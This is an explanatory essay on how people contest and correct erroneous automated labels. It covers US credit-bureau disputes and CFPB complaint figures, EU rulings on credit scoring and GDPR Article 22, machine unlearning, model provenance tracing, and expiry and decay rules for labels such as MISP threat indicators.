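The definition of an error would matter just as much. If furnishers confirm 80% of wrong entries, as in the earlier example, a study that counted only entries the bureau changed after a dispute would find one error in five, even if people disputed every one. A study that counted everything people called an error would find too many. To avoid both problems, researchers would have to check entries against original contracts and payment records.

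### Complaints and relief

The credit bureaus don't publish how many people get an error fixed by disputing it with them directly. The public figures cover complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies and asks for a reply. People who complain to the CFPB have usually already had a dispute fail, or report that they have.

The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), about 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, including 5.1 million about the three national bureaus. These totals count complaints rather than people, and someone with one false debt can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

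Companies closed 40% of the credit and consumer reporting complaints with "non-monetary relief", which usually means they changed something in a file. They closed 51% with only an explanation and 10% with an administrative response, which a company can use if, for example, it suspects fraud or thinks an unauthorized third party filed the complaint.

The average combines very different rates at the bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to drop in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate did not fall similarly.

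Yet the CFPB reports that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both sets of figures can be right. Complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled while the number closed with relief rose by about 60%, so the share that led to relief probably fell. The total also doesn't show how often each bureau gave relief. If the 5.1 million complaints were evenly divided, Experian would have received 1.7 million and given relief in fewer than 17,000. Equifax and TransUnion would then have needed to give relief in about 61% of theirs to reach the total.

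An increase in baseless complaints might explain a fall in the relief rate as large as TransUnion's, but not Experian's. If a bureau gets 1,000 complaints and fixes 200 real errors one year, then gets the same 200 errors and 1,000 extra baseless complaints the next, its relief rate halves even though it treats everyone as before. For extra complaints alone to cut Experian's rate from 20% to 1%, the total would have had to grow twentyfold, and it only doubled. Extra complaints also would not have reduced the number of Experian complaints that ended in relief, which fell according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025).

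A change in how Experian classified its answers is harder to rule out. The CFPB learned that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. Suppose a bureau receives 100 complaints and corrects 10 entries because of them. In another 20 cases, an ordinary dispute has already led to a correction. The bureau can report a relief rate of 10% or 30%, depending on whether it counts those 20. If it also returns 50 of the remaining complaints as third-party filings and leaves them out of the total, the rate rises to 20% or 60%, even though nobody has received any more help.

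According to the CFPB's annual report, when companies chose the wrong category, they most often recorded an explanation when the person had actually received relief. The published relief rates may therefore be somewhat too low. Relief also doesn't always mean that an error was corrected. Equifax sometimes deleted entries when it ran out of time, whether or not the furnisher had confirmed them, so some people had accurate debts removed.

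ProPublica connects the falling rates with the weakening of the CFPB. In February 2025 the CFPB's new acting director ordered it to stop nearly all work, and the agency later froze investigations and dropped enforcement cases. Equifax, the bureau whose rate held up, had accepted the consent order in January 2025. The timing is consistent with ProPublica's explanation, as is the rise in relief rates in the years after the CFPB criticized the bureaus in 2022.

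The comparison is still between three companies that may not have counted relief in the same way. The Equifax order doesn't specifically mention complaints to the CFPB. TransUnion attributes its decline to a new process that sends poorly documented third-party complaints to another internal channel. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about its own decline.

### Credit-repair firms, bots and AI agents

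In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million items. If each of them worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item. At that rate, either computers settle most disputes or people barely look at them. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since hired more staff but did not say how many.

The bureaus argue that much of this work is pointless. Credit-repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones, and lenders have good reason to want accurate records of default. Experian argued in July 2025 that the vast majority of recent CFPB complaints about it were illegitimate. The CFPB now largely agrees about the causes, attributing large numbers of duplicate and baseless complaints to credit-repair firms, social media influencers, language models and AI agents. These complaints delay help for people with real errors.

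The CFPB has not published a count of complaints written by AI. A reader couldn't tell from the text alone which were baseless, since someone with a real error can also ask a chatbot to write the letter. The December 2025 report found that the bureaus also reuse answers, sending some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times.

In 2025, companies formally rejected about 470,000 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,000 as unauthorized third-party filings, together about 9% of all the complaints the CFPB sent them. That is far from a vast majority, though companies may also have doubted many complaints that they closed with an explanation.

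One national credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, made more than 90% of the rejections for suspected fraud. All the other companies together made fewer than 47,000. Since people often complain about several bureaus at once, it seems unlikely that nearly all of the fraud went to one of them, so either that bureau rejected many real complaints or the others answered many false ones.

Consumer advocates say that the bureaus throw out real disputes as third-party filings, as they apparently did with Sheppard's. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee earlier found the bureaus' methods of detecting third parties too broad. A third party may lawfully file a complaint if it has the person's permission and discloses its role, so even a correct "third-party" label doesn't show that the disputed debt is real.

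Disputing an error repeatedly can make it harder to correct. Someone whose error survives two disputes will probably write again, perhaps with help. A filter that treats repetition or professional wording as a sign of abuse would then reject a valid dispute because earlier ones had failed to fix the error or because the person had help writing it.

The CFPB changed its complaint portal in June 2026, citing abuse that it linked to credit-repair firms and influencers, Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*. Users who create an account must now verify an email address and a phone number, and companies have a new manual for classifying their responses to complaints. If the bureaus follow the manual, future relief rates will be easier to compare with one another, but not with those from earlier years.

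The portal also tells people to use the bureaus' own dispute process before complaining. The CFPB is considering a new category that would let the bureaus return complaints from anyone who hasn't done so. This would require reliable records of who has filed a dispute, but the December 2025 report suggests the bureaus don't have them.

| Who was asked | Share of complaints said to follow an earlier dispute, 2024 to mid-2025 |
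|---|---|
| Consumers | About 90% |
| Experian | About the same, and usually slightly higher |
| Equifax | About 37% |
| TransUnion | About 30% |

If Equifax returned every complaint for which it found no earlier dispute, at least 53% of the returned complaints would come from people who say they had filed one. Some of these people may be mistaken or lying. But Equifax may also have missed some earlier disputes, since the CFPB found that it had to piece together each person's disputes from several systems.

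ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the CFPB announced it would stop publishing what people write in their complaints, calling the accounts one-sided and not very representative. That is a fair reason not to use them to estimate how common errors are. They may still help identify the kinds of error that exist, since a few detailed accounts of the same fault may be enough to prompt an investigation.

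Consumers can still go to court. Federal consumer protection lawsuits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting disputes, according to a report by the legal data company Lex Machina covered in Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Lex Machina expects AI tools to prompt more of these lawsuits.

### The Experian lawsuit and the Equifax order

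The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, accusing it of much the same conduct as Equifax. *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB's summary of the case, alleges that Experian routinely sent disputes to furnishers and adopted their answers despite evidence that some of them were unreliable, and that it let deleted debts return when a new furnisher reported them. Experian denies the accusations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

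The case continued after the change of government. Law360 reports that in March 2025 the judge refused the CFPB's request for a pause. The court dismissed some claims because they were filed too late but let the CFPB amend its complaint, and in October it rejected Experian's latest attempt to have claims dismissed. After a further ruling in January 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence, so no court had decided whether the allegations are true. The CFPB had approved a similar case against TransUnion in July 2024, but settlement talks ended soon after the new administration took office, and the case never reached court.

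Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty and to change how it handles disputes. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that. The order forbids it from adopting a furnisher's answer without evaluating it. If the answer is illogical, Equifax must try to resolve the problem, asking the furnisher for more information if necessary. It must also review a person's earlier disputes before dismissing a new one as frivolous.

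Equifax must keep everything about a dispute in one searchable record for three years (one year for phone recordings). It must have matching rules that identify a deleted debt even when a different furnisher reports it. People filing disputes online must be able to choose from all the dispute descriptions and see examples of the documents Equifax will accept.

These rules would help someone like Sheppard, who has a letter that contradicts the furnisher. They would do less for someone who has no documents and whose creditor keeps repeating a plausible but wrong answer, because nothing about that answer is illogical.

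To catch such creditors, the order requires Equifax to track how often each one gives illogical answers, how often people dispute its entries again, and how often it confirms what it reported. Equifax must use these measures to identify those whose data it should remove altogether. But a creditor that confirms 99% of its disputed entries may keep excellent records or may never check them. To tell the difference, Equifax would have to compare a sample of the confirmed entries with the original contracts and payments. The measures listed in the order don't include this comparison.

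## What contesting a label requires when many systems hold it

Rebecca Sheppard had a legal right to dispute the student loan on her credit reports and a letter supporting her case, but she still had to sue. A right to contest a label can fail in several other ways, and in even more when other systems hold copies of the label.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the principle that people deserve a fair hearing before an authority acts against them). They sort existing procedures first by whether the law fixes the details in advance, such as a deadline for the answer, or only declares that a right to contest exists. They also sort them by whether the law supplies grounds on which a person is entitled to win, or only a process. Sheppard's disputes failed even though American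 credit-reporting law has both deadlines and grounds.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a procedure that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021. The organisation tells people about a decision and their right to contest it, explains it, and gives them a way to challenge it, which leads to a review. That sequence suits a single decision by a single organisation, but if other organisations hold the label, somebody also has to send them the result of the review.

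### Six conditions

Suppose Joan Petrie's false fraud flag has reached a lender, another company's fraud detector and the shared list of closed merchant accounts. She needs six things to get rid of it. For each one, the right-hand column of the table shows what happens if she lacks it but has the other five.

| Condition | What Petrie needs | If only this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that the payment firm flagged her | She argues with the lender, which only read the flag |
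| Reasons | To learn that the foreign orders caused it | She sends tax returns, which are beside the point |
| Access to the evidence | The list of suspicious orders | She can't match them to the customers who received their machines |
| A reviewer who does not rely on the label | Someone who looks at the orders afresh | The reviewer sees a high risk score and upholds the flag |
| Power to correct | A reviewer who can change the flag | A sympathetic employee apologises and the flag stays |
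| Delivery | A correction sent to everyone who received the flag | The payment firm clears her and the other three still refuse her |

If each of the six conditions holds for 90% of the people who need it, independently of the others, all six hold for only about 53% of those people (0.9⁶). Most laws cover only some of the six conditions, and many apply only to the organisation that made the final decision.

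### Who has to answer

A lender that refuses someone because of a score it bought usually can't explain the score, and the company that sold the score can reply that it didn't refuse anyone. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave that reply to a woman known in court papers as OQ. She had been unable to get a loan and wanted to see SCHUFA's data about her and have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

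The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's position in *OQ v Land Hessen* on December 7, 2023, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, therefore applies to the bureau. The article prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

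The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender would have to explain something it didn't understand. The ruling lets people like OQ contest the score with the bureau, which can change it.

The ruling's reach depends on how lenders use the score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. A score with a weaker influence may fall outside Article 22 and still do a lot of harm. Suppose five lenders, deciding independently, each refuse 20% of applicants like Petrie, and a poor score raises that to 40%. No lender relies on the score alone, but the chance that all five refuse her rises from 0.03% to 1%.

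Article 22 also does not apply if a person genuinely weighs the case before deciding. The GDPR protects individuals, so Petrie could use it as a sole trader but might not be able to if a company owned the shop.

The text of Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that they would replace the prohibition. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the member states' compromise text of April 2026 kept the prohibition. But it would let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the final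 talks can't start before then (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

### Notice, reasons and evidence

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of the resulting ruling, Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure it actually used clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how they affected the result. Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be appropriate.

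For Petrie, such an explanation might be that the model would not have flagged her if fewer than ten of her forty orders had come from a country that didn't match the card. She would then know which orders to find records for. She would learn much less from a statement that the model uses "transaction patterns", or from several thousand numerical weights.

Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that they must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't rule out access in every case where a trade secret is at stake. This improves access to the evidence, but a customer may still have to challenge a secret factor without seeing it.

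Two articles of the EU's AI Act add rights to notice and explanation, but not to correction. Under Article 26(11), organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. Article 86 lets someone significantly harmed by such a decision ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and in access to essential services, until December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date was August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in the Act's Chapter III, which contains Article 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter,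 but it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so probably no one can rely on it before December 2027. Even then, Petrie might not benefit much. The Act counts most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so she could ask the lender for an explanation but not the payment firm.

Online platforms already have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform applied, whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how to appeal. The Act meets the first two conditions better than the other European laws do, but if another platform bans a user because of a shared label, the user may still not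 learn where the label came from.

In the United States, similar rights often depend on whether a label legally counts as a "consumer report". In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in California, claiming that the scores it gives employers to rank candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold disputes how they describe its use of data. If courts accept the claim, an employer would have to show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute errors with Eightfold. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this would give people rights against the company that issued the label as well as the one that acted on it.

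### A reviewer who can disagree

Article 22 calls for human involvement when somebody contests a decision. The Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain for free and forbids platforms from settling those complaints by automated means alone. But a human reviewer can rely on a label as completely as a program can. A reviewer who opens Petrie's file and sees a risk score of 91, a refusal by a lender and an entry on the shared list has three reasons to uphold the flag, but the flag produced all three.

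A firm can measure how much its reviewers depend on the label by hiding it from half of them. Suppose reviewers clear 30% of contested accounts when they see only the transactions and 8% when they also see the score. Seeing the score then changes the outcome of many appeals. The decisions made with the score may be more accurate, because the model may detect things that people miss, and the firm would have to investigate some of the disputed accounts to find out. But Petrie gets no independent check from an appeal whose result is determined by the label.

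The burden of proof also matters. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to justify the decision, since the person contesting it seldom has the information to prove it wrong. Petrie's appeal would succeed if the payment firm had to show that her orders were fraudulent, because no cardholders had disputed them. If she had to show that they were honest, she might need forty foreign customers to write to a company they had never heard of.

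Reviewers also need the power to change what they find. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. This right is easy to apply to an entry such as "defaulted in May" but much harder to apply to a prediction. A score of 91 may be what the model calculates from accurate inputs, so a firm can argue that it has nothing to correct. Article 22 is more useful for predictions because it lets a person contest the decision without proving that a particular fact is false.

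### Delivering the correction

Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The organisation must also name those recipients if the person asks. This is far stronger than the American rule, under which a credit bureau notifies only the past recipients the person names.

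A payment firm can't notify a lender that reads its scores without its knowledge, or companies that got its flag from another recipient. Each recipient therefore needs its own provenance record listing everyone it sent the flag to. If the firm sends a flag to 40 companies and each passes it to five more, the firm's own record covers only 40 of the 240 holders.

With such records, a firm can issue a recall notice, as a car maker does for a faulty brake. In the notice, the firm should identify the flag, state what replaces it and why, and tell recipients whether the error also affects shops other than Petrie. Recipients should confirm what they changed, including any decisions based on the flag. Otherwise the lender could delete the flag but keep Petrie on its own list of refused applicants.

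The order of corrections matters when systems use each other's labels. Suppose the payment firm's model uses a bank's risk rating, and the bank's model uses the payment firm's flag. The payment firm clears Petrie on Monday, but on Tuesday its model uses the bank's unchanged rating and flags her again. Either firm could test its own correction on Monday and see it work, because the error returns only when its model next uses the other firm's label. Both firms have to set aside the other's label and recalculate from their own evidence before they reconnect their systems.

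A US court ordered a clean-up of this kind for Rahinah Ibrahim, the doctoral student whom an FBI agent had put on the no-fly list by mistake. In 2014 Judge Alsup told the government to search its watchlists and related records for her, including those that supplied watchlist data to Canada and Australia. Wherever officials found the agent's mistake, they had to delete it or add a correction in the same paragraph, with a warning not to rely on the mistaken information. They also had to swear that they had done so and explain how.

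The order meets the delivery condition unusually well because it covered the copies and required proof, but it came after about eight years of litigation. It corrected only the 2004 mistake, so it didn't entitle Ibrahim to a visa or remove the other reasons that the government kept secret.

### Why correcting a record doesn't correct a model

Suppose the company that trained a fraud detector on the payment firm's old flags also uses the current flag as an input. Its detector starts each shop at 10 points, then adds 30 if the payment firm has flagged it and 25 if it sells second-hand goods to many foreign buyers. Those two additions come from fitting the detector to past cases, including Petrie's. The detector blocks any shop with 30 or more points.

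| What somebody corrects | Petrie's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 + 30 + 25 = 65 | Blocked |
| The flag in the payment firm's database | 65 | Blocked |
| The detector's stored copy of the flag | 10 + 25 = 35 | Blocked |
| That copy, then retraining without Petrie's old case | 10 + 24.9 = 34.9 | Blocked |
| That copy, then retraining with every false flag of the same kind corrected | 10 + 5 = 15 | Accepted |

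The payment firm's correction does nothing by itself because the detector never reads the firm's database. Correcting the stored copy works at once and takes almost no effort, but the 25 points for her type of shop remain. Those points come from hundreds of mistaken flags like hers, so removing only her case hardly changes them.

The effect also depends on whether the company deletes the false examples or corrects them. If the payment firm flagged six out of ten similar shops and was wrong about three, the detector learns a fraud rate of 60%. Deleting the three false cases lowers it to three out of seven, or 43%. Relabelling them as honest lowers it to the true figure of 30%. A privacy law that lets people erase their data could therefore leave similar shops worse off than one that lets people correct it.

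Retraining a small fraud model is cheap, and many companies do it regularly anyway. A large language model can take months and many millions of dollars to train, so no developer will retrain one just to correct a single shop's label. Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model.

One version splits the training data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Petrie's case affects only one of the ten, so the company can delete it and retrain that model for about a tenth of the cost. The saving disappears if the company has many errors to remove. With 100 false flags scattered at random, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the company will almost certainly have to retrain all ten. The combined model may also be less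 accurate, since each part learns from less data.

Other methods adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the examples. They are faster but provide weaker guarantees, and researchers have found that a little further training can bring back material that had apparently been removed from a language model. Even perfect unlearning is a poor match for this problem, because it would produce the model that would have existed without Petrie's record, and that model would still block her, with a score of 34.9.

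None of this affects other models trained on the detector's outputs. In *Model Maps*, Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 families of AI models and found that developers can lose track of a source after only a few steps. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But OLMo 3's training data included prompts from another data set, and Llama had rewritten some of those prompts several steps earlier.

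The maps record 13 kinds of dependency and distinguish sources that a system consults live from those it used once. This distinction is very useful for a recall, because a system that consults the payment firm's model live gets the correction with its next request, while one trained on old flags needs a notice and a new training run.

The current maps would not be enough to carry out a recall, though. A recall has to find a model's descendants, and the maps trace only its ancestors. They list data sets and models but don't show which ones contain Petrie's flag. Hong and colleagues built them by hand from public documents, and the map for OLMo 3 alone has 681 items. All but one of the 15 had links to sources that nobody had named. Hong and colleagues want regulators to make developers disclose these dependencies, but expect companies to object that the information is a trade secret. Developers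 could instead give it to a regulator in confidence, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires for disputed explanations.

Sometimes a regulator makes a company destroy its model. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts to over 130 stores, all for supposed matches to one stored picture. In December 2023 the agency banned Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security. The order also required the company to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

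Deletion is easier to check than unlearning, since one only has to confirm whether the model still exists. It also destroys whatever the model had learned correctly, which matters little for a shoplifting alarm but would matter a lot for a good cancer test. And it doesn't undo what store employees did to customers because of the alerts. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must tell customers when it adds them to the database or acts against them, and investigate their complaints.

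### Secret lists, groups and people who never find out

Telling people about a label is hardest to defend when the label is part of an investigation. US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them for money laundering, and such a warning would give a guilty customer time to move the money. But the case for secrecy weakens as the consequences become visible. Once a bank has closed an account or an airline has refused to let someone board, a criminal has good reason to suspect a label, while an innocent person still doesn't know what to contest.

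Several measures would help without warning anyone early. An issuer could delay notice until the investigation ends or a fixed period runs out. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could examine secret labels without waiting for a complaint, preferably starting with those that have led to refusals elsewhere. Issuers can also send corrections to other organisations in secret, so a bank that has cleared a customer has no reason to leave its earlier suspicion in their files. None of these measures lets the person answer the accusation, though their answer is often the quickest way to find an innocent explanation.

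When a label applies to a group, one successful appeal may not correct it. If Petrie wins hers, the payment firm may add her to a list of exceptions and keep flagging other sewing-machine dealers. The mistake is in the 25 points that the model gives all of them, not in any dealer's file. One dealer can't show that the points are wrong, since the firm can reply that the model is right on average. A hundred dealers who pooled their records might show that the model flags 60% of honest shops in the trade. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which would give the dealers a way to present such evidence.

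Some people never learn that they have a label. When a company uses risk scores to choose who gets an offer, the people it leaves out don't notice a decision, so they have nothing to appeal. Most of the rights described here depend on somebody knowing enough to ask. When one label is found to be faulty, usually only the issuer can find the other people affected, by searching its records for cases with the same fault.

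### Who should do the work

A serious objection to relying on appeals is that the people harmed by a label have to correct it themselves. Those who have little time or money, or who don't speak the firm's language well, are the least likely to manage it. According to Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), the obstacles to challenging an automated decision include a lack of information, systems that are hard to understand and rights that are weak in practice.

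Appeals can leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. If 2% of the wronged users and 0.5% of the others appeal, the platform gets 5,750 appeals. Perfect reviewers would restore 1,000 posts, a reversal rate of 17%, and 49,000 mistakes would remain. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but those figures cover only the decisions people complained about.

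An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen removals would find about 50 errors, an error rate of roughly 5%. It would also include people who had never complained. But it would correct only the errors in that sample, and auditors might miss facts that only the user knows, such as that an apparently abusive post was a joke between friends.

Representative complaints spare individuals some of the work. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and lets EU countries allow such organisations to act without that authorisation. An organisation that receives hundreds of similar complaints can spot a pattern that no single person would see, and it can afford an expert. But somebody still has to notice the problem, and the organisation will tend to choose cases that help many people over an unusual error that severely harms one person.

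Duties on issuers could reach far more people. When an appeal succeeds, the issuer could be required to find the cause of the error and correct the labels of everyone else it affected, without waiting to hear from them. If one faulty rule caused 30,000 of the platform's 49,000 remaining errors, a single successful appeal could lead to 30,000 corrections. An issuer would have reason to call each error isolated, so an outsider would have to check its explanations against a random sample.

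These duties depend partly on appeals. Landau and colleagues note that challenges can reveal systemic errors, and Kaminski and Urban want an individual right in addition to system-wide regulation. Petrie knows that a magazine article brought her forty foreign orders in a week, which an auditor with only the payment records would not know.

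## Expiry and decay of labels

Unlike an appeal, expiry also helps people who don't know about a label or have no time to fight it. If the payment firm's flags lapsed after a year, Joan Petrie and the other sewing-machine dealers would lose theirs even if they didn't know they had been flagged. But expiry also removes correct labels, and it fails if another system issues the label again before the time runs out.

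### Four ways to end a label

A label with fixed expiry has full force until a set date and none afterwards. A label with gradual decay loses weight continuously. With a half-life of 12 months, for example, it keeps 50% of its weight after one year and 25% after two. A label with scheduled re-verification lapses unless somebody rechecks the case and finds grounds to renew it. Deletion on correction removes a label of any age once somebody shows it is wrong.

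Suppose a firm has 1,000 false fraud flags and 1,000 true ones, and nobody complains about any of them. Suppose also that a yearly review would drop 80% of the false flags and 5% of the true ones.

| Rule | False flags after three years | True flags after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry at three years | None | None |
| Decay with a 12-month half-life | 1,000, at 12.5% of their weight | 1,000, at 12.5% of their weight |
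| Yearly re-verification | 8 | 857 |
| Deletion on correction | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Re-verification does best because it is the only one of the four that produces new evidence without waiting for a complaint. But it takes about 4,100 reviews, and the result would be much worse if the reviewers relied on the flag they were checking. Expiry and decay take almost no work, so a firm can apply them to every label it holds.

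### Time limits on credit records

The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* bars American credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative entries after seven. Bureaus can still report older entries for large loans, life insurance of $150,000 or more, and jobs that pay at least $75,000 a year.

The law also specifies that if a lender writes off a debt or sends it to collection, the seven years begin 180 days after the start of the delinquency that led to that step. Someone who stops paying on January 1, 2020 should therefore lose the entry at the end of June 2027, even if the lender sells the debt in 2023 and the buyer sells it again in 2025. The sales are not new evidence about the borrower. The rule works only if each new owner reports the original delinquency date.

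These limits apply to bureau reports, not to lenders' own records. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, notes that a card company could apparently refuse someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy it had recorded itself.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023, cases C-26/22 and C-64/22), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German credit bureaus may not keep a record that a court has released someone from their remaining debts for longer than the public insolvency register does. Two people had wanted the credit bureau SCHUFA to delete this information. According to the court, the register shows it for six months, while the bureaus' code of conduct let them keep it for three years.

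The release is meant to let people take part in economic life again. DataGuidance explains that after six months their interests therefore outweigh the public's interest in the information, and the bureau has to delete it as soon as possible. Taylor Wessing (2023) adds that the court doubted whether a bureau should hold a parallel copy even during the six months, but left that question to the German court.

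German courts then disagreed about how long a credit bureau may keep records of debts that people had paid late. 2B Advice's *Schufa ruling* (2025) reports that on April 10, 2025, Cologne's appeal court applied similar reasoning to these records and ruled that a bureau may not store them longer than the public register of debtors does. A day later, Munich's appeal court ruled that keeping a settled default on record for three years can be justified, depending on the case, and is justified at least for a debt of several thousand euros that had gone unpaid for years (OLG München, *Zulässigkeit der dreijährigen Speicherung von Daten über erledigte Zahlungsstörungen*, 2025).

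Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on credit bureaus' storage of such data on December 18, 2025. According to OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 23.12.2025* (2025), it held that the bureaus pursue legitimate interests under the GDPR. Munich's case-by-case approach also starts from those interests, which it weighs against the borrower's.

### Decay in a threat-sharing system

Security teams can't wait years for a label to expire, because a criminal may use an internet address for only a few days. Many of them share warnings through MISP, an open-source platform that holds addresses, file fingerprints and even bank accounts that fraudsters have used. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, proposed a decay formula for these entries:

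score = base_score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)).

The base score, from 0 to 100, reflects how reliable the entry was to begin with. The platform calculates it from tags that describe the source and the threat. In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), an entry with one tag worth 100 and another worth 75, weighted equally, gets 87.5. The variable t is the time since somebody last saw the threat, and τ (tau) is the entry's lifetime, after which the score is zero. With a high decay speed, δ (delta), the score drops quickly at first, while with a low one it stays high until near the end of the lifetime.

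An address that hosts malicious software might have a base score of 80. The internet provider gives its customer a week to clean up the machine, so τ is seven days. Other blacklists need about two days to take effect, so Mokaddem and colleagues want the score to halve after two days, which requires a δ of about 1.8. (The paper gives 0.55, which is the value of the exponent 1/δ.) The score is then about 53 after one day, 40 after two, 21 after four and zero after seven. If the provider gives the address to an honest customer the following week, a system that ignores expired entries will no longer block it.

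Mokaddem and colleagues chose a lifetime for phishing links by studying 583,783 of them and how often people saw each one. They settled on five days, with the score falling by half after three. In a two-month simulation, about 40% of the links that the formula removed were still in use. A single lifetime may be too crude. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a study that adjusted lifetimes to the habits of particular hacking groups. For one group that changes its addresses quickly, the score of an 18-day-old entry fell from 64 to 3.25.

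Mail servers consult email blocklists before accepting a message. Blocklists compiled by a program often drop an address automatically after a period without new spam from it. Those compiled by people are more likely to keep it until the owner or internet provider asks for removal and shows that the problem is fixed. Automatic lists can detect that spam has stopped because they use decoy mailboxes that keep accepting messages from blocked addresses. If those mailboxes also blocked the addresses, every spammer would appear to have stopped. Removing an address from a blocklist also doesn't change the copies that mail servers have already saved.

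### The refresh problem

Any of these clocks can fail if it starts again whenever somebody repeats the label. With a half-life of h months, a label that is t months old has a weight of

2^(−t/h).

If a label's weight has a half-life of h months, but a downstream system reissues the label every r months and restarts the clock each time, the weight falls only to 2^(−r/h) before it returns to 100%. With a 12-month half-life and a reissue every six months, the weight falls to 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, and averages about 85% over time. Without the reissues, it would fall to about 3% after five years.

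Suppose the payment firm flags Petrie in March because of her foreign orders. A bank copies the flag into its own risk file in September. The payment firm renews its flag the next March because of the bank's file, and the two companies keep renewing their flags because of each other's records.

| Months since the foreign orders | Latest event | Weight if each reissue restarts the clock | Weight by age of the evidence |
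|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Payment firm flags her | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | Bank copies the flag | 100% | 71% |
| 12 | Payment firm renews it | 100% | 50% |
| 18 | Bank renews it | 100% | 35% |
| 36 | Payment firm renews it again | 100% | 12.5% |

Neither firm would do this if it ignored labels below half weight and checked the other's file only every 13 months, because the label's weight would have dropped to 47% by then. More frequent checks, which a firm might consider more careful, keep the label in use.

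Passing on a label's reduced weight, instead of resetting it to 100%, works if the label decays by half-life but fails if its weight drops slowly at first. With a one-year half-life, a label reissued at 71% after six months takes another six months to reach 50%, just as it would have without being reissued. But a MISP phishing link with a score of 100 falls only to about 89 in its first day. If a different system reissued it every day with the current score as the new base, it would still have about 55 points after five days, when it should have none.

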